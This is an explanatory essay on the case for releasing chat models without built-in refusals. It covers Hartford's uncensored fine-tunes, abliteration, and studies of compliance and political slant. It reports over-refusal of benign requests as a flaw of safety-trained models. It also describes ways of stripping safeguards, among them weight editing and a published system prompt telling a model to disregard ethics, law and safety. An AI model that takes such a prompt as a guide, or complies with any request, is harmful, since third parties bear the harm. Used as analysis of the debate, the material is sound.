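# Composable alignment: the case for releasing fine-tuned models without built-in refusals

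## How chat models learn to refuse, and the proposal to leave refusals out

Composable alignment is a proposal that developers publish chat models, the kind of artificial intelligence behind products such as ChatGPT, without built-in values. The published model would still follow instructions and hold a conversation. The deployer, who runs the model for its users, would then choose a set of values and add it as a separate part. "Alignment" here means whatever makes a model act on somebody's idea of good conduct. Its most visible sign is the refusal, a reply in which the model declines a request, usually on grounds of harm, law or ethics.

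Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft software engineer, made the proposal in 2023, while releasing chat models that seldom refuse. The best known are WizardLM-Uncensored and the Dolphin series. Such models are called uncensored fine-tunes, and many people now build on them. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by 10a Labs of where these models are used, found that the Dolphin family powers 30% of the 1,643 applications it identified on the code-sharing site GitHub.

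Whether values can be a separate part depends on how a chat model comes by them in the first place.

### Where refusals come from

Every chat model begins as a pretrained model, which can only continue text. Its developers run trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) through a large neural network and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next token well. Most of the text comes from the web, and developers add computer code, digitised books and scientific papers (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). The network learns statistical patterns in human writing, along with a good deal of the web's information about explosives, drugs and malware.

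A pretrained model makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with five more questions, because text on the web often does. Developers therefore train it further, on far less material, to answer requests and hold a conversation, and the result is an instruct model. (Many researchers call the pretrained model a "base" model, which is the usage in *Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate such models. Hartford uses that word too.)

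The best-known method for this further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns from their choices to score answers, and training then pushes the chat model towards answers that score well. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to problems that are hard to specify, since people often cannot put their preferences into words. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard pipeline, in which the model learns to imitate good answers before the comparing and scoring begin. During the scoring stage, a penalty usually keeps the model close to where it started. OpenAI used this pipeline for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and people preferred its answers to those of much larger models guided only by a well-chosen prompt.

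The same procedure teaches a model both helpfulness and values. If the people comparing answers rate a polite refusal above instructions for a bomb, the model learns to refuse in the same way it learned to be useful. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes training a language model on over 100,000 pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, which cover writing, instruction following and safety in a single round. For unsafe requests, the preferred answer is a refusal. The developers found that refusals written by people raised the model's refusal rate and made it forget things it had learned before, while refusals the model had generated itself taught it to decline unsafe requests without that damage. So the wording of the sample refusals can affect a model's behavior far beyond unsafe requests.

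*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public, 2026) describes legions of workers at large companies who instruct models when and how to refuse. The models still comply with some harmful requests, and users complain that they also decline harmless or legitimate ones, which is called over-refusal.

### How the fine-tunes of 2023 picked up ChatGPT's refusals

Some developers release open weights, publishing a model's parameters for anyone to download, run and change. An outsider can then train the model further on a smaller dataset to make a new model, called a fine-tune. In the spring of 2023 the usual starting point was LLaMA, a family of pretrained models from Meta. Turning LLaMA into a chat model required a large stock of good answers to train on, and paying people to write them was expensive, so the makers of Alpaca, Vicuna, Koala and several other models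 used answers from ChatGPT instead.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested what this kind of copying transfers. They trained models of between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online, including about 50,000 from one sharing site after removing duplicates and other languages. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on more targeted tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the copies improved little or not at all over the pretrained models they were built on. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-structured manner and very little of its knowledge. Refusals would probably transfer well in this way, because a refusal is a manner of answering and takes no knowledge that the smaller model lacks.

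In his May 2023 essay *Uncensored Models*, Hartford explains that Alpaca, Vicuna, WizardLM and their relatives refuse requests because their training data includes ChatGPT's refusals among the sample answers. A model learns from these samples when to refuse and how to word the refusal, "like a big brother teaching little brother". His example from WizardLM's training data is a request to imagine being a spy and hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in the last letters of some motivational quotes about success. The reply in the dataset is a refusal on the grounds that an AI assistant cannot help with illegal or unethical activities, including espionage.

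The example is well chosen because nobody wanted that refusal. OpenAI presumably did not set out to stop word games, and WizardLM's developers took the reply along with tens of thousands of others. More recent work suggests that the stock phrasing of refusals makes the problem worse. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained on fifteen wordings of a refusal answered more harmless requests that look harmful than models trained on one wording.

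According to Hartford, models that learned from ChatGPT inherited its cultural, legal and political leanings as well as its refusals. ChatGPT is a black box and outsiders cannot know why OpenAI made its choices, he writes, but anyone can observe that it generally fits American popular culture, keeps to American law and leans liberal and progressive. He supports the claim about its politics with links to press commentary and a Brookings article, but does not measure it himself.

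Hartford and others who made uncensored fine-tunes therefore went back to the training data, removed the refusals and the answers they judged biased, and trained the pretrained model on what was left.

### Hartford's four reasons

Hartford begins by conceding that OpenAI's alignment is "actually pretty good" for general purposes, and that it is "unarguably" right for a popular public chatbot to resist dangerous and controversial questions, such as those about bombs and methamphetamine. He adds that alignment protects the company behind the service politically, legally and in its public relations. He objects to building a single set of refusals into every model, regardless of who runs it or for what purpose, rather than to refusals as such.

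He then gives four reasons why models without refusals should exist.

His first reason is that people's values differ. He argues that American popular culture is one culture among many, that countries contain factions, and that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve their own model. He is claiming both that no single correct alignment exists and that, even if one did, OpenAI would have no special right to define it. A reader who thinks some values really are better than others can reject the first claim and still accept the second.

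The essay's next reason is that refusals block legitimate uses. A novelist may need characters who rape, torture and murder, as in *Game of Thrones*. Erotic roleplay is legal. Some people are merely curious, and wanting to know how someone builds a bomb is different from building one. This last example seems to conflict with the essay's concession that a public chatbot should not explain bomb-making. The two passages agree only if the right answer depends on where the model runs. Hartford probably means this, and it fits everything he has written since, but it makes his argument depend heavily on the distinction between a public service and a private machine.

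Hartford's third argument is that he owns the computer the model runs on, so the model should do what he wants, as his toaster and his car do. When he asks a question, he wants an answer and does not want the model "arguing with" him. His organisation, Quixi AI (formerly Cognitive Computations), lists among its core values a "Right to Keep and Bear Computations", after the right to bear arms in the US Constitution.

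Hartford's final reason is composability. He writes that anyone who wants to design a composable alignment must start from an unaligned instruct model, because otherwise there is nothing to build on. He does not argue for this claim, although it turns his complaint about ChatGPT's behavior into a proposal for how to publish models. It gets three short sentences, less space than he gives to toasters and lighters. He also links to a leaked memo by a Google researcher, remarking that even Google knows all this is inevitable, but does not develop the point.

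He gave more detail later in 2023, in remarks to 404 Media for *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, a news article about the venture capital firm's grant for the computing power behind Dolphin. "I do not oppose alignment," he told the reporter, who had got answers about suicide methods and mass deportation out of his models. He described his work as putting alignment and instruction training into separate layers, and said that whoever hosts the service should choose the alignment, rather than having it built into the instruct model. That way, Catholic community services, Planned Parenthood, Disney and Chick-fil-A could each have their own AI.

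He also told 404 Media that "the information is already in the base model", which is the closest he comes to an argument about harm. If the pretrained model already contains the dangerous facts, a fine-tune that merely leaves out refusals adds no new ones. This is right as far as it goes, and it follows from how pretraining works. But a pretrained model only continues text, and people train it to follow instructions because its knowledge is otherwise hard to get at. His remark therefore doesn't settle whether an uncensored fine-tune makes the information easier to use.

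People with quite different politics support the complaint that a closed company sets everyone's values in secret. Abeba Birhane, who studies racist and sexist bias in training data at Mozilla and Trinity College Dublin, told 404 Media that the open datasets she examines are bad, but that outsiders can at least inspect them, which they cannot do at OpenAI. She was defending openness, which is a weaker position than defending models without refusals.

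### The argument as five premises

Hartford never argued step by step that a published chat model should come without built-in refusals. Getting from his remarks to that conclusion requires roughly the following.

1. The fine-tune is value-free. In the essay it is an "unaligned" base, and the later Dolphin model cards promise that the model does not impose its ethics on anyone. There is a modest reading, on which the model seldom refuses, and an ambitious one, on which it has no values at all. The plea for Democratic and Republican models needs something close to the ambitious reading, because a group that wants its own model gains little from a foundation that already leans some other way.

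2. Alignment can be added afterwards, and only to an unaligned instruct model. These are two claims. That a deployer can add values later is a matter of engineering. That a deployer can add them only to a model without any is much stronger, and it is the part that calls for publishing uncensored weights. If a deployer could just as well put new values on top of an ordinary instruct model, people could have composable alignment without uncensored models.

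3. Deployers will add it. Hartford advises them to and never argues that they do. Yet his own concession depends on it, because he agrees that public chatbots should resist dangerous questions, and a public chatbot that runs an uncensored model resists them only if somebody has added the means.

4. Built-in refusals cost more than they prevent. The novelist, the roleplayer and the curious reader stand for the costs. The remark about the base model is there to show that refusals prevent little.

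5. Responsibility lies with the user or the deployer. The essay closes by telling readers that they answer for whatever they do with the output, as they would with a knife or a car. The "or" in this premise hides a difficulty, since the user and the deployer may be different people with different ideas of who was supposed to be careful.

The premises do not all support the same argument. A Catholic charity that offers the public an advice service, for example, is the deployer of a model that a separate developer published. The charity can choose values, put them between the model and the people who type questions, and keep them there whether or not a given visitor likes it. Hartford describes this situation in his composability reason and in his remarks to 404 Media about service providers.

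When someone downloads a model and runs it on their own laptop, the deployer and the user are the same person, so there is no third party to add a refusal layer. The owner could add one, much as people install software to keep themselves off social media, and could remove it at any time. But people who cite the ownership reason want a machine that does not argue with them, so they have no use for a layer that makes it refuse some requests.

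So the ownership and composability cases concern different people, and either can fail without the other. The ownership case depends only on built-in refusals doing more harm than good and on the owner answering for the consequences, so evidence that deployers neglect layers does not weaken it. The composability case depends on the layer existing and working. Evidence that private owners misuse these models might not undermine it if only businesses had access to them, but once the weights are public, the charity and the person with the laptop download the same file. A defender of composability therefore has to accept private use too, and a defender of ownership cannot answer worries about private use by pointing to a layer that private owners have no reason to add.

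The other two reasons divide the same way. Wanting different models for different faiths and parties is an argument for composability, since somebody has to build the Christian model and offer it to Christians. The case of the novelist whose requests are refused is mostly about ownership, because she wants fewer refusals without anyone else's values in their place.

### What the promised layer became

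The word "layer" has meant several things since 2023, and the changes are visible in model cards, the descriptions that makers publish with their models on the hosting site Hugging Face.

The earliest version of the proposal is technically ambitious. It appears on the card of QuixiAI's *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored*, a model that the May 2023 essay already links to. The stated intent is a WizardLM without built-in alignment, so that alignment "of any sort" can be added separately, for example with an "RLHF LoRA". A LoRA, or adapter, is a small set of extra weights that is trained separately and can be attached to a model or removed. Such an adapter would make alignment a separate part in a fairly literal sense. Making one would take work, because RLHF needs people to compare answers, or some substitute for them, and the card does not include an example of such an adapter.

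Dolphin followed in the summer, and the files of the first model in the series, Cognitive Computations' *dolphin-llama-13b*, date from July 2023. In *Dolphin*, the project's announcement, Hartford explains that his team removed refusals, avoidance and bias from the data to get a model "upon which can be layered your personalized alignment LoRA". He repeats that sentence on the model's card, where he also warns that the model will comply with any request, "even unethical ones", and advises users to "implement your own alignment layer before exposing the model as a service". The card presents alignment both as a personal adapter for individuals and as a safety measure for businesses, without distinguishing the two.

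The same advice appears on the card Hartford wrote for the small Llama 2 version of *Dolphin*, which 404 Media's reporter tried, and on the card for *dolphin-2.2-70b* from dphn, the account that now publishes the series. By then the sentence about a LoRA was gone, and the latter card has no explanation of what an alignment layer consists of or how to get one. It does list a new talent for "conversation and empathy", with a promise that Dolphin will care about the user's feelings. These claims appear a few lines from the statement that the maker has removed alignment, which suggests that by alignment he mainly meant refusing and moralising.

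With Dolphin 3.0, the alignment layer became text in the system prompt, the standing instructions that whoever runs a model places before the conversation. In *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, Hartford, Gitter and BlouseJury tell users to set "tone and alignment" there. They pitch the model to businesses with the line "You decide the alignment," and complain that companies like OpenAI change system prompts and model versions as they please, can see every query, and offer a one-size-fits-all alignment that does not suit the application. The listing on Ollama, a program for running models at home, dates the model to around January 2025 and shows 3.5 million downloads.

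Three things changed along with the wording. The layer became very easy to add, since anyone can type a paragraph and almost nobody can run RLHF. It also moved out of the model's weights and into a system prompt, which a private user can write and delete. And the 2025 card omits the advice, given in the 2023 cards, to add a layer before offering a service. Instead, the makers remind users to set the system prompt, because otherwise the model will act in a default way "that might not be what you want". The sample prompt on the card has nothing to do with harm. It makes Dolphin a programming assistant that writes only in Go, even for a user who asks for Python. A few lines after the pitch to businesses, Hartford and colleagues turn to the private owner and call the model "an extension of your will", so the card once again gives both the ownership reason and the composability reason.

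WizardLM-Uncensored and Dolphin 3.0 both started from pretrained models, but dphn's later *Dolphin X1 8B* started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to converse and to refuse. Featherless' *Dolphin X1 8B* (2025) dates the model to October 2025. Its makers call it an effort to "directly uncensor" Llama while keeping its abilities, and they report a pass rate of about 96% on 4,500 commonly refused prompts. If that is right, people can make an unaligned instruct model from an ordinary release, which weakens the argument that composable alignment needs special publishers who keep refusals out from the start. A deployer who dislikes Meta's values would still have to uncensor the model or find someone who had.

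The other card belongs to dphn's *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF*, a model that the Dolphin team made with the AI service Venice.ai. Here too, users set the alignment in the system prompt. But the makers also publish the prompt they used themselves, which is meant to make the model "as uncensored as possible" by telling it to disregard ethics, law and safety. They used the system prompt, which was supposed to hold the deployer's values, to tell the model to have none. A model without refusals should not need such an instruction, so some reluctance presumably remained in the weights.

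### The case as others make it now

Hartford is no longer the only advocate of models without refusals, and the two best-known newer advocates each make one half of his argument.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann wrote Heretic, a program that automatically removes refusals from published models. His case, as Michigan Public reports it, is close to the ownership reason but more political. He argues that AI models are tools, like search engines, and that criminal use is a consequence of that. He objects that a "very small set of entities" now decides what is acceptable, which he thinks creates a stifling intellectual climate. He also argues, as the 2023 essay does not, that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, the existing power structure will become permanent. His reported remarks don't mention adding a layer, and his argument about power would still have force if every premise about layers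 were false.

Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, sells something much closer to composability. Its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, offers an unrestricted model to security testers, content moderation teams and defence contractors. It also offers a separate "Policy Gateway", in which customers write their own rules as code and keep audit records. The slogan is "AI that does what you allow and nothing you don't". This is a commercial version of the arrangement Hartford described in 2023, with the customer as the service provider, able to buy the policy layer instead of building it.

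At the end of August 2026 the company released a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, without many of the usual safeguards. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (2026) links the model's appeal to over-refusal. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model that June, many customers complained that it refused entirely benign questions about cybersecurity and biology. Gizmodo's writer accepts that over-refusal is a problem but calls it reckless to solve it by removing safeguards altogether. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected instead that American companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities with no regulation at all.

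Abliteration keeps some limits on its models. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the models will not write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. This is a choice of values that the seller made before any deployer had a say, though most people will think it sensible.

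## Whether a fine-tune without refusals is free of values

The first premise could mean only that an uncensored fine-tune rarely refuses. It could also make the stronger claim that the model has no values at all. This would mean that the model has no opinions and favors neither side of a contested question, and that it has no dispositions, such as a tendency to agree, hedge or be optimistic.

A model that always answers may still leave things out. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in six languages. They separated "hard" censorship, meaning refusals and canned denials, from "soft" censorship, where an answer omits or plays down something important. The models typically showed one kind but not both.

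### How seldom the models refuse

In 2023, a 404 Media reporter asked a small Dolphin model about suicide and about persecuting a minority. It answered the first question with a warning and a crisis line number, and the second with an explanation of why the idea was bad. When the reporter pressed, it complied both times. The reporter also asked why some races supposedly have lower intelligence. ChatGPT refused to answer, WizardLM-Uncensored called the topic controversial but said there was some evidence, and Dolphin replied that no valid evidence supports the claim.

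One reporter asked a handful of questions, and the same model may answer differently on another day. Still, the two models gave opposite answers to a question of fact, though the same person had made both and described both as having no built-in alignment. Removing refusals can't explain the difference, which presumably came from their different pretrained models and training data.

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) measured refusals on a larger scale, starting from 8,608 model repositories on Hugging Face whose makers had probably meant to weaken or remove safety training. Sokhansanj tested only 20 of these models, chosen to cover the main families and sizes, and compared them with five unmodified ones: two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and one model each from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek. Nearly all the prompts were plain requests, without trickery, for such things as election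 disinformation, criminal instructions and ways around regulations. Another language model classified the replies, and partial help counted as compliance. On average, the modified models complied with 74.1% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 18.8%.

The journal version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), which describes a final set of 50 prompts, reports figures of 80.0% and 19.2%. For that version, Sokhansanj compared several judges with hand-made labels for 300 replies. On whether a reply complied, the original judge matched the labels 89% of the time and its replacement, GPT-5, 99.7%. The exact percentages deserve some caution because Sokhansanj published a two-page notice on the article in January 2026, but the gap is very large under either judge.

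Individual models varied widely around the averages. In the preprint, the most compliant modified model helped with 96% of the requests and the least compliant with 35%, which is less than the unmodified DeepSeek model's 41%. Two versions of WizardLM-Uncensored reached 84% and 82%. The modified models complied least with requests for biased or stereotyping content. Sokhansanj suggests that people who build datasets for removing refusals may not have prioritized those requests. If so, their views about which refusals were worth removing have shaped these models.

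Dolphin's makers give another reason why some caution survives, writing that language models learn the identity of a safe, harmless assistant from pretraining, even without specific safety data. They report no controlled comparison, but the claim poses a problem for Hartford's original plan. If the pretrained model already leans towards caution, leaving refusals out of the later training won't produce a model free of values.

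### Political and cultural slant

It is fairly easy to tell whether a reply is a refusal, but measuring slant requires someone to decide what counts as neutral. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) summarizes older research, including Santurkar and colleagues (2023) and Rozado (2024). It reports that instruct models lean left on social and cultural questions, but that early tests exaggerated how far, and that small changes in the format of a question can change the result.

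Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) tried to build a better scale in *Only a Little to the Left*. They took 89 political statements from a long-running academic survey and a popular online quiz, wrote a paraphrase and a politically reversed version of each, and asked for a response in ten different ways. For each side of politics, they took the share of answers agreeing with that side's statements and subtracted the share disagreeing. They then subtracted the left's figure from the right's and halved the result, which gives each model a score from −1 (left) to 1 (right).

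A study collected 88,110 answers from 11 models and scored them on a left-right scale. The pretrained models scored around zero. The instruct models made from them scored further left in all three open-weight families tested, and none of the 11 models was clearly on the right. This supports Hartford's suspicion that a model picks up political leanings when its developers teach it to be an assistant.

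A score of zero doesn't necessarily mean a model is balanced, though, because a model that agrees with both a statement and its opposite also scores zero. The pretrained models were erratic. One of Meta's scored moderately left when prompted for its opinion and strongly right when prompted with "please respond".

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found a left lean earlier, in the training data. They used language models to classify documents sampled from six training datasets as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the four pretraining datasets, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. In two datasets that developers later used to turn the pretrained Olmo 3 into an assistant, the ratios were 6.28 and 4.46 to one, though these datasets held less political material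 overall.

They then gave the models 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. The pretrained Olmo 3 already leaned the same way as its later versions, but more weakly, and it had no statistically significant stance on two of eight policy issues. Its stances on the eight issues had a correlation of about 0.9 with those in its training documents. But eight issues is a small sample, the correlation doesn't establish that the documents caused the stances, and Olmo 3 was the only model whose training data they could examine at every stage.

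The two studies disagree on whether a pretrained model sits near the centre or slightly to the left, but they agree that training it to answer requests moves it further left. An uncensored fine-tune is an instruct model, so it has had that training. After the refusals were removed from WizardLM-Uncensored's training data, the remaining answers were still ChatGPT's. A left-leaning answer about taxation is not a refusal, so it would stay in the data unless somebody noticed it and judged it biased. Neither study tested any of Hartford's models, so their leftward lean is a prediction.

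Models can have social biases as well as political ones. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews research in which instruct models favoured women and Black people as job applicants and disfavoured people with disabilities, while pretrained models showed these biases much less. It also covers work in which training on people's preferences reduced explicit bias but left implicit bias in place. An aligned model may therefore look fair partly because it has been trained not to express its biases, in which case a fine-tune that removes this restraint would expose them.

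The most direct test compares one model before and after somebody removes its refusals. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, did this for an Nvidia model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, and for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The uncensored versions were the product of abliteration, the usual name for editing a finished model's weights to suppress refusals. (The start-up Abliteration presumably took its name from it.)

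Ko used pairs of opposed statements, mostly about the status of Taiwan and a few about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. A score of +1 means that the model always affirms the position of the Republic of China (Taiwan's official name) and rejects Beijing's, and −1 means the reverse. Each pair appeared in English, in Chinese with the Traditional characters used in Taiwan, and in Chinese with the Simplified characters used in mainland China.

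The Nvidia model scored +0.58 on Taiwan's status in Traditional characters and +0.05 on the same sentences in Simplified ones. Removing its refusals changed its scores by at most 0.06. Qwen changed more. The original refused 23 of 27 times when asked about Tiananmen, while the edited version never refused, and its scores on Taiwan rose by 0.21 to 0.34. Yet the edited Qwen's answers still affirmed, in English and in both Chinese scripts, that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. Its Chinese answers also still used Beijing's official names for the events of 1989 without attribution.

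Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and the scale uses the constitution of the Republic of China as its reference, so a reader in Beijing would put the zero somewhere else. Moving the zero wouldn't change the comparison between the original and edited models. The bigger limitation is that Ko tested only two pairs of models, all four heavily compressed to fit on a home computer.

### Conduct when there is nothing to refuse

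*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested whether removing refusals changes decisions unrelated to harm. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read a fixed set of analysts' briefs and a debate, then predicted whether a share would rise or fall. Fafuła ran this for 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, with original and edited versions of one model from Google's Gemma family and one from Qwen, and collected 21,600 decisions. No model refused, so if the edit had removed only refusals, the two versions of each model should have behaved alike.

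The edited Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often. Fafuła had registered a prediction of this increase in advance. In an exploratory analysis, both edited models also used fewer words of doubt when criticising their own decisions. Stated confidence fell very slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen. None of the models showed any skill at picking shares, so the extra optimism did not reflect better judgement.

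Fafuła compares the result with emergent misalignment, the 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that training a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly far outside that task. The comparison is limited because optimism about Polish shares isn't malicious, and nothing in the experiment suggests that removing refusals makes a model hostile. The experiment also concerns edited models, and a defender of Hartford's first method could fairly reply that fine-tuning a pretrained model on data without refusals avoids that editing.

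Even so, that method can't produce a model with no dispositions. Gemma and Qwen had their own rates of optimism before anyone edited them. A model that has to predict a rise or a fall will predict a rise at some rate, and any rate counts as an inclination.

### Deleting biased answers and obeying every request

Deciding which training answers are biased enough to delete is hard, even for researchers working from written definitions. *Only a Little to the Left* reports agreement of 0.77 between two of its researchers who labelled statements as left or right, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In a study by Ceron and colleagues, two people marked whether documents supported or opposed various policies, and their agreement averaged about 0.65 and fell to 0.48 on financial policy.

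Simple rules still involve judgement. Ko found that keyword rules from a family of Taiwan benchmarks, one of them Ko's own, gave failing marks to the models closest to Taiwan's official position. This was mostly because the answers reported or denied Beijing's claim. Deleting training answers by their wording risks the same mistake.

Deleting "biased" answers is a value judgement. It may be a good one, and a fine-tuner who publishes the dataset, unlike OpenAI, lets others check it. But the remaining answers still reflect the fine-tuner's idea of the political centre. Ceron and colleagues think that real political neutrality is impossible, because giving every opinion equal room could mean including defences of Nazism.

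Obedience looks like a better candidate for a neutral rule because the user supplies the aims, but it still favours the user whenever a request would hurt somebody else. The natural defence is Hartford's comparison with a toaster, which nobody thinks has values when it burns the bread. The comparison is reasonable as a point about who deserves the blame, but less convincing as a description of the model, because a pretrained model isn't obedient until its developers make it so by choosing which answers to reward.

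Obedience also doesn't determine how a model answers a question. A user who asks whether the evidence supports a claim hasn't told the model which answer to give. WizardLM-Uncensored and Dolphin both answered the question about race and intelligence, but their lack of refusals could not determine what they answered.

A model's readiness to comply can be mistaken for an opinion. After the edit, Ko's Nvidia model became more likely to answer yes to every direct question about Taiwan, whichever side that answer favoured. In Traditional characters, the probability that it would call Taiwan a country rose from 0.22 to 0.51, and the probability that it would call Taiwan part of the People's Republic rose from 0.42 to 0.60. A model that answers yes to both questions has no consistent view on Taiwan, but someone who asks only one of them will think it does.

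### The reply that the model need not be empty

These points do little to weaken the case for composable alignment, which requires only a model that is more neutral than the usual instruct model and easier for a deployer to steer, not one free of values. There is some evidence that fine-tunes without refusals meet both requirements.

Qwen's answers about 1989 are the best example of a model improving when it stops refusing. In Traditional characters, the original model was about as likely to affirm that the army fired on civilians as to affirm that it did not (0.57 against 0.58), while the edited model clearly separated the two claims. "More neutral" may be the wrong description of this change, since the original's scores on 1989 were already close to zero and the edit moved them away from zero, towards the historical record.

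Faulborn and colleagues found that rewording the request could not move instruct models to the other side of the political spectrum, but moved pretrained models a good deal. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites research in which models often gave left-leaning answers even to prompts designed to evoke conservative views. When Ko gave the edited Qwen a four-sentence system prompt, its scores on Taiwan rose to between +0.93 and +0.97.

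These results support the reply less than they seem to. Ko tried the system prompt only on the edited Qwen, so the experiment doesn't show whether the original would have followed it just as well. Faulborn and colleagues varied how they asked for a response but never told a model which political view to take. The pretrained models' responses shifted, but in no particular pattern, which is of little use to a deployer. Besides, Hartford doesn't publish pretrained models.

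In their results, however, GPT-4, an ordinary commercial model with its safety training intact, scored close to the centre. At least on this measure, a developer can reduce slant without removing refusals.

The reply is strongest where the bias comes from the refusals themselves, as when Qwen would not discuss 1989. For opinions that a model expresses in ordinary answers, the reply is a reasonable guess that hasn't been directly tested.

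### Whether every group needs a model without refusals

Suppose a Catholic charity, one of the groups Hartford thinks deserve their own model, sets out to build one. It will want answers about marriage, abortion and forgiveness that agree with the Church's teaching, and probably some refusals, though not the same ones as OpenAI. Removing refusals doesn't supply those answers, and it helps the charity only where the built-in refusals cover something it wants to discuss. On other topics, a Catholic model would differ from ChatGPT in the content of its answers, which someone has to provide.

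Ko's figures suggest that most of the change in Qwen's score on Taiwan came from the system prompt, which told the model what to affirm. In Simplified characters, removing the model's refusals raised the score from −0.36 to −0.15, and adding the system prompt then raised it to +0.95. In Traditional characters, removing the refusals raised it from −0.07 to +0.20, and adding the prompt raised it to +0.97.

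But the test was easy for the system prompt, because the prompt stated the facts the questions were about. Ko expects that a prompt asserting the opposite would have worked too. A religion or a political party has views on far more than four sentences can list, and a group that wants those views to show up reliably in unexpected conversations may need its own training data. Ceron and colleagues' findings suggest that such data would have some effect, since the most lopsided datasets they studied were associated with the clearest stances. They also note that earlier attempts to train a chosen political leaning into models produced only slight shifts, and that changing a model's politics in one language can change them in others.

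A group also has to agree on what it wants the model to affirm. Ko's system prompt describes the Republic of China (Taiwan) as a sovereign state, and Ko explains that even the subject of that sentence can be controversial. In the constitutional reading that Ko prefers, the Republic of China is the state and Taiwan is the area it now governs. The Democratic Progressive Party's 1999 resolution says that Taiwan is the country and that "Republic of China" is its name under the present constitution. By Hartford's principle, each side of this dispute deserves its own model. Qwen's refusals are already gone, so each side would have to write its own position into the system prompt.

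## Adding alignment by further training

A system prompt doesn't change a model's weights. In 2023 Hartford proposed the more thorough approach of training values into the model, which he said must start out unaligned. Researchers have since trained values into finished models many times, so there is good evidence on whether this works. There is less evidence on whether the model has to start out unaligned.

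### The laboratory precedent

Anthropic had already published a method for making a helpful model harmless. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) began with a helpful-only model, which they had trained on people's judgements of usefulness but not of harm. They gave it requests designed to provoke bad answers, which it usually gave. They then asked the same model to criticise its answer against a written principle and rewrite it. In their example, the model first recommends an app for getting into a neighbour's wifi, then rewrites its answer to call this an invasion of privacy and advise against it. They drew the principles at random from a list of 16 and collected four rewrites for each of about 183,000 requests.

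They trained a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful answers so that it would stay useful. The harmless model therefore learned from text the helpful-only model wrote, but its training did not start from that model's weights. A second stage resembled RLHF, except that a model, again guided by the principles, judged which of two answers was less harmful. People still judged helpfulness. Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human feedback alone, and the models rarely dodged a question. With too much training, they became preachy and told users things like "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

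Some of this supports Hartford. The values are in a short list, so a developer can change them without paying people to label thousands of new answers. Bai and colleagues also write that developers should adapt the principles to a model's intended use and to where people will use it.

In June 2023, Nathan Lambert, who wrote a book on RLHF, argued in Interconnects' *Open-source LLMs' harmlessness gap* that building the new uncensored models follows Anthropic's logic of making a helpful model first, but said he didn't know whether it "agrees with the spirit of the work". He did not explain the remark. The obvious difference is that Anthropic keeps the helpful-only model inside the company and adds harmlessness training before it releases anything. The publisher of an uncensored fine-tune releases the helpful-only model and leaves that training to strangers, who may not do it.

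Lambert doubted that open-source developers could add alignment by further training. He argued that a step-by-step process suits a tightly focused organisation, while open-source developers had completed only the first of about five steps and lacked the preference model that the next ones depend on. He also wondered who would pay to make a published model harmless. One reader replied under the article that fine-tuning would soon be trivially easy on a decent workstation, so anyone who wanted a more cautious model could make one. The reader was right at least about the cost, mainly because of adapters.

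### How an adapter changes a model

Most of a language model's weights belong to large matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. While processing a token, the model holds a list of, say, 4,096 numbers, multiplies it by a matrix W and gets a new list. Full fine-tuning can change every number in W. A LoRA adapter (the letters stand for "low-rank adaptation") leaves W alone and adds a correction made from two much thinner matrices:

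W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and columns, and the adapter has rank r = 16. A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns, reduces the 4,096 input numbers to 16. B, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, expands those 16 back to 4,096, and the model adds the result to W's output. BA is zero at the start of training, so the model behaves exactly as it did before the adapter was added. Training adjusts only A and B.

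Each thin matrix holds 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, so the two together hold 131,072. W holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216. Training the adapter therefore changes only 0.78% as many numbers as fully fine-tuning W would. Adapters are usually less than 1% of the size of the model, according to *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026).

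The saving limits the adapter to changing W's output in at most 16 independent directions, because its whole effect passes through those 16 numbers. That is plenty for many changes of manner, but experiments would have to show whether it is enough for a religion's moral teaching.

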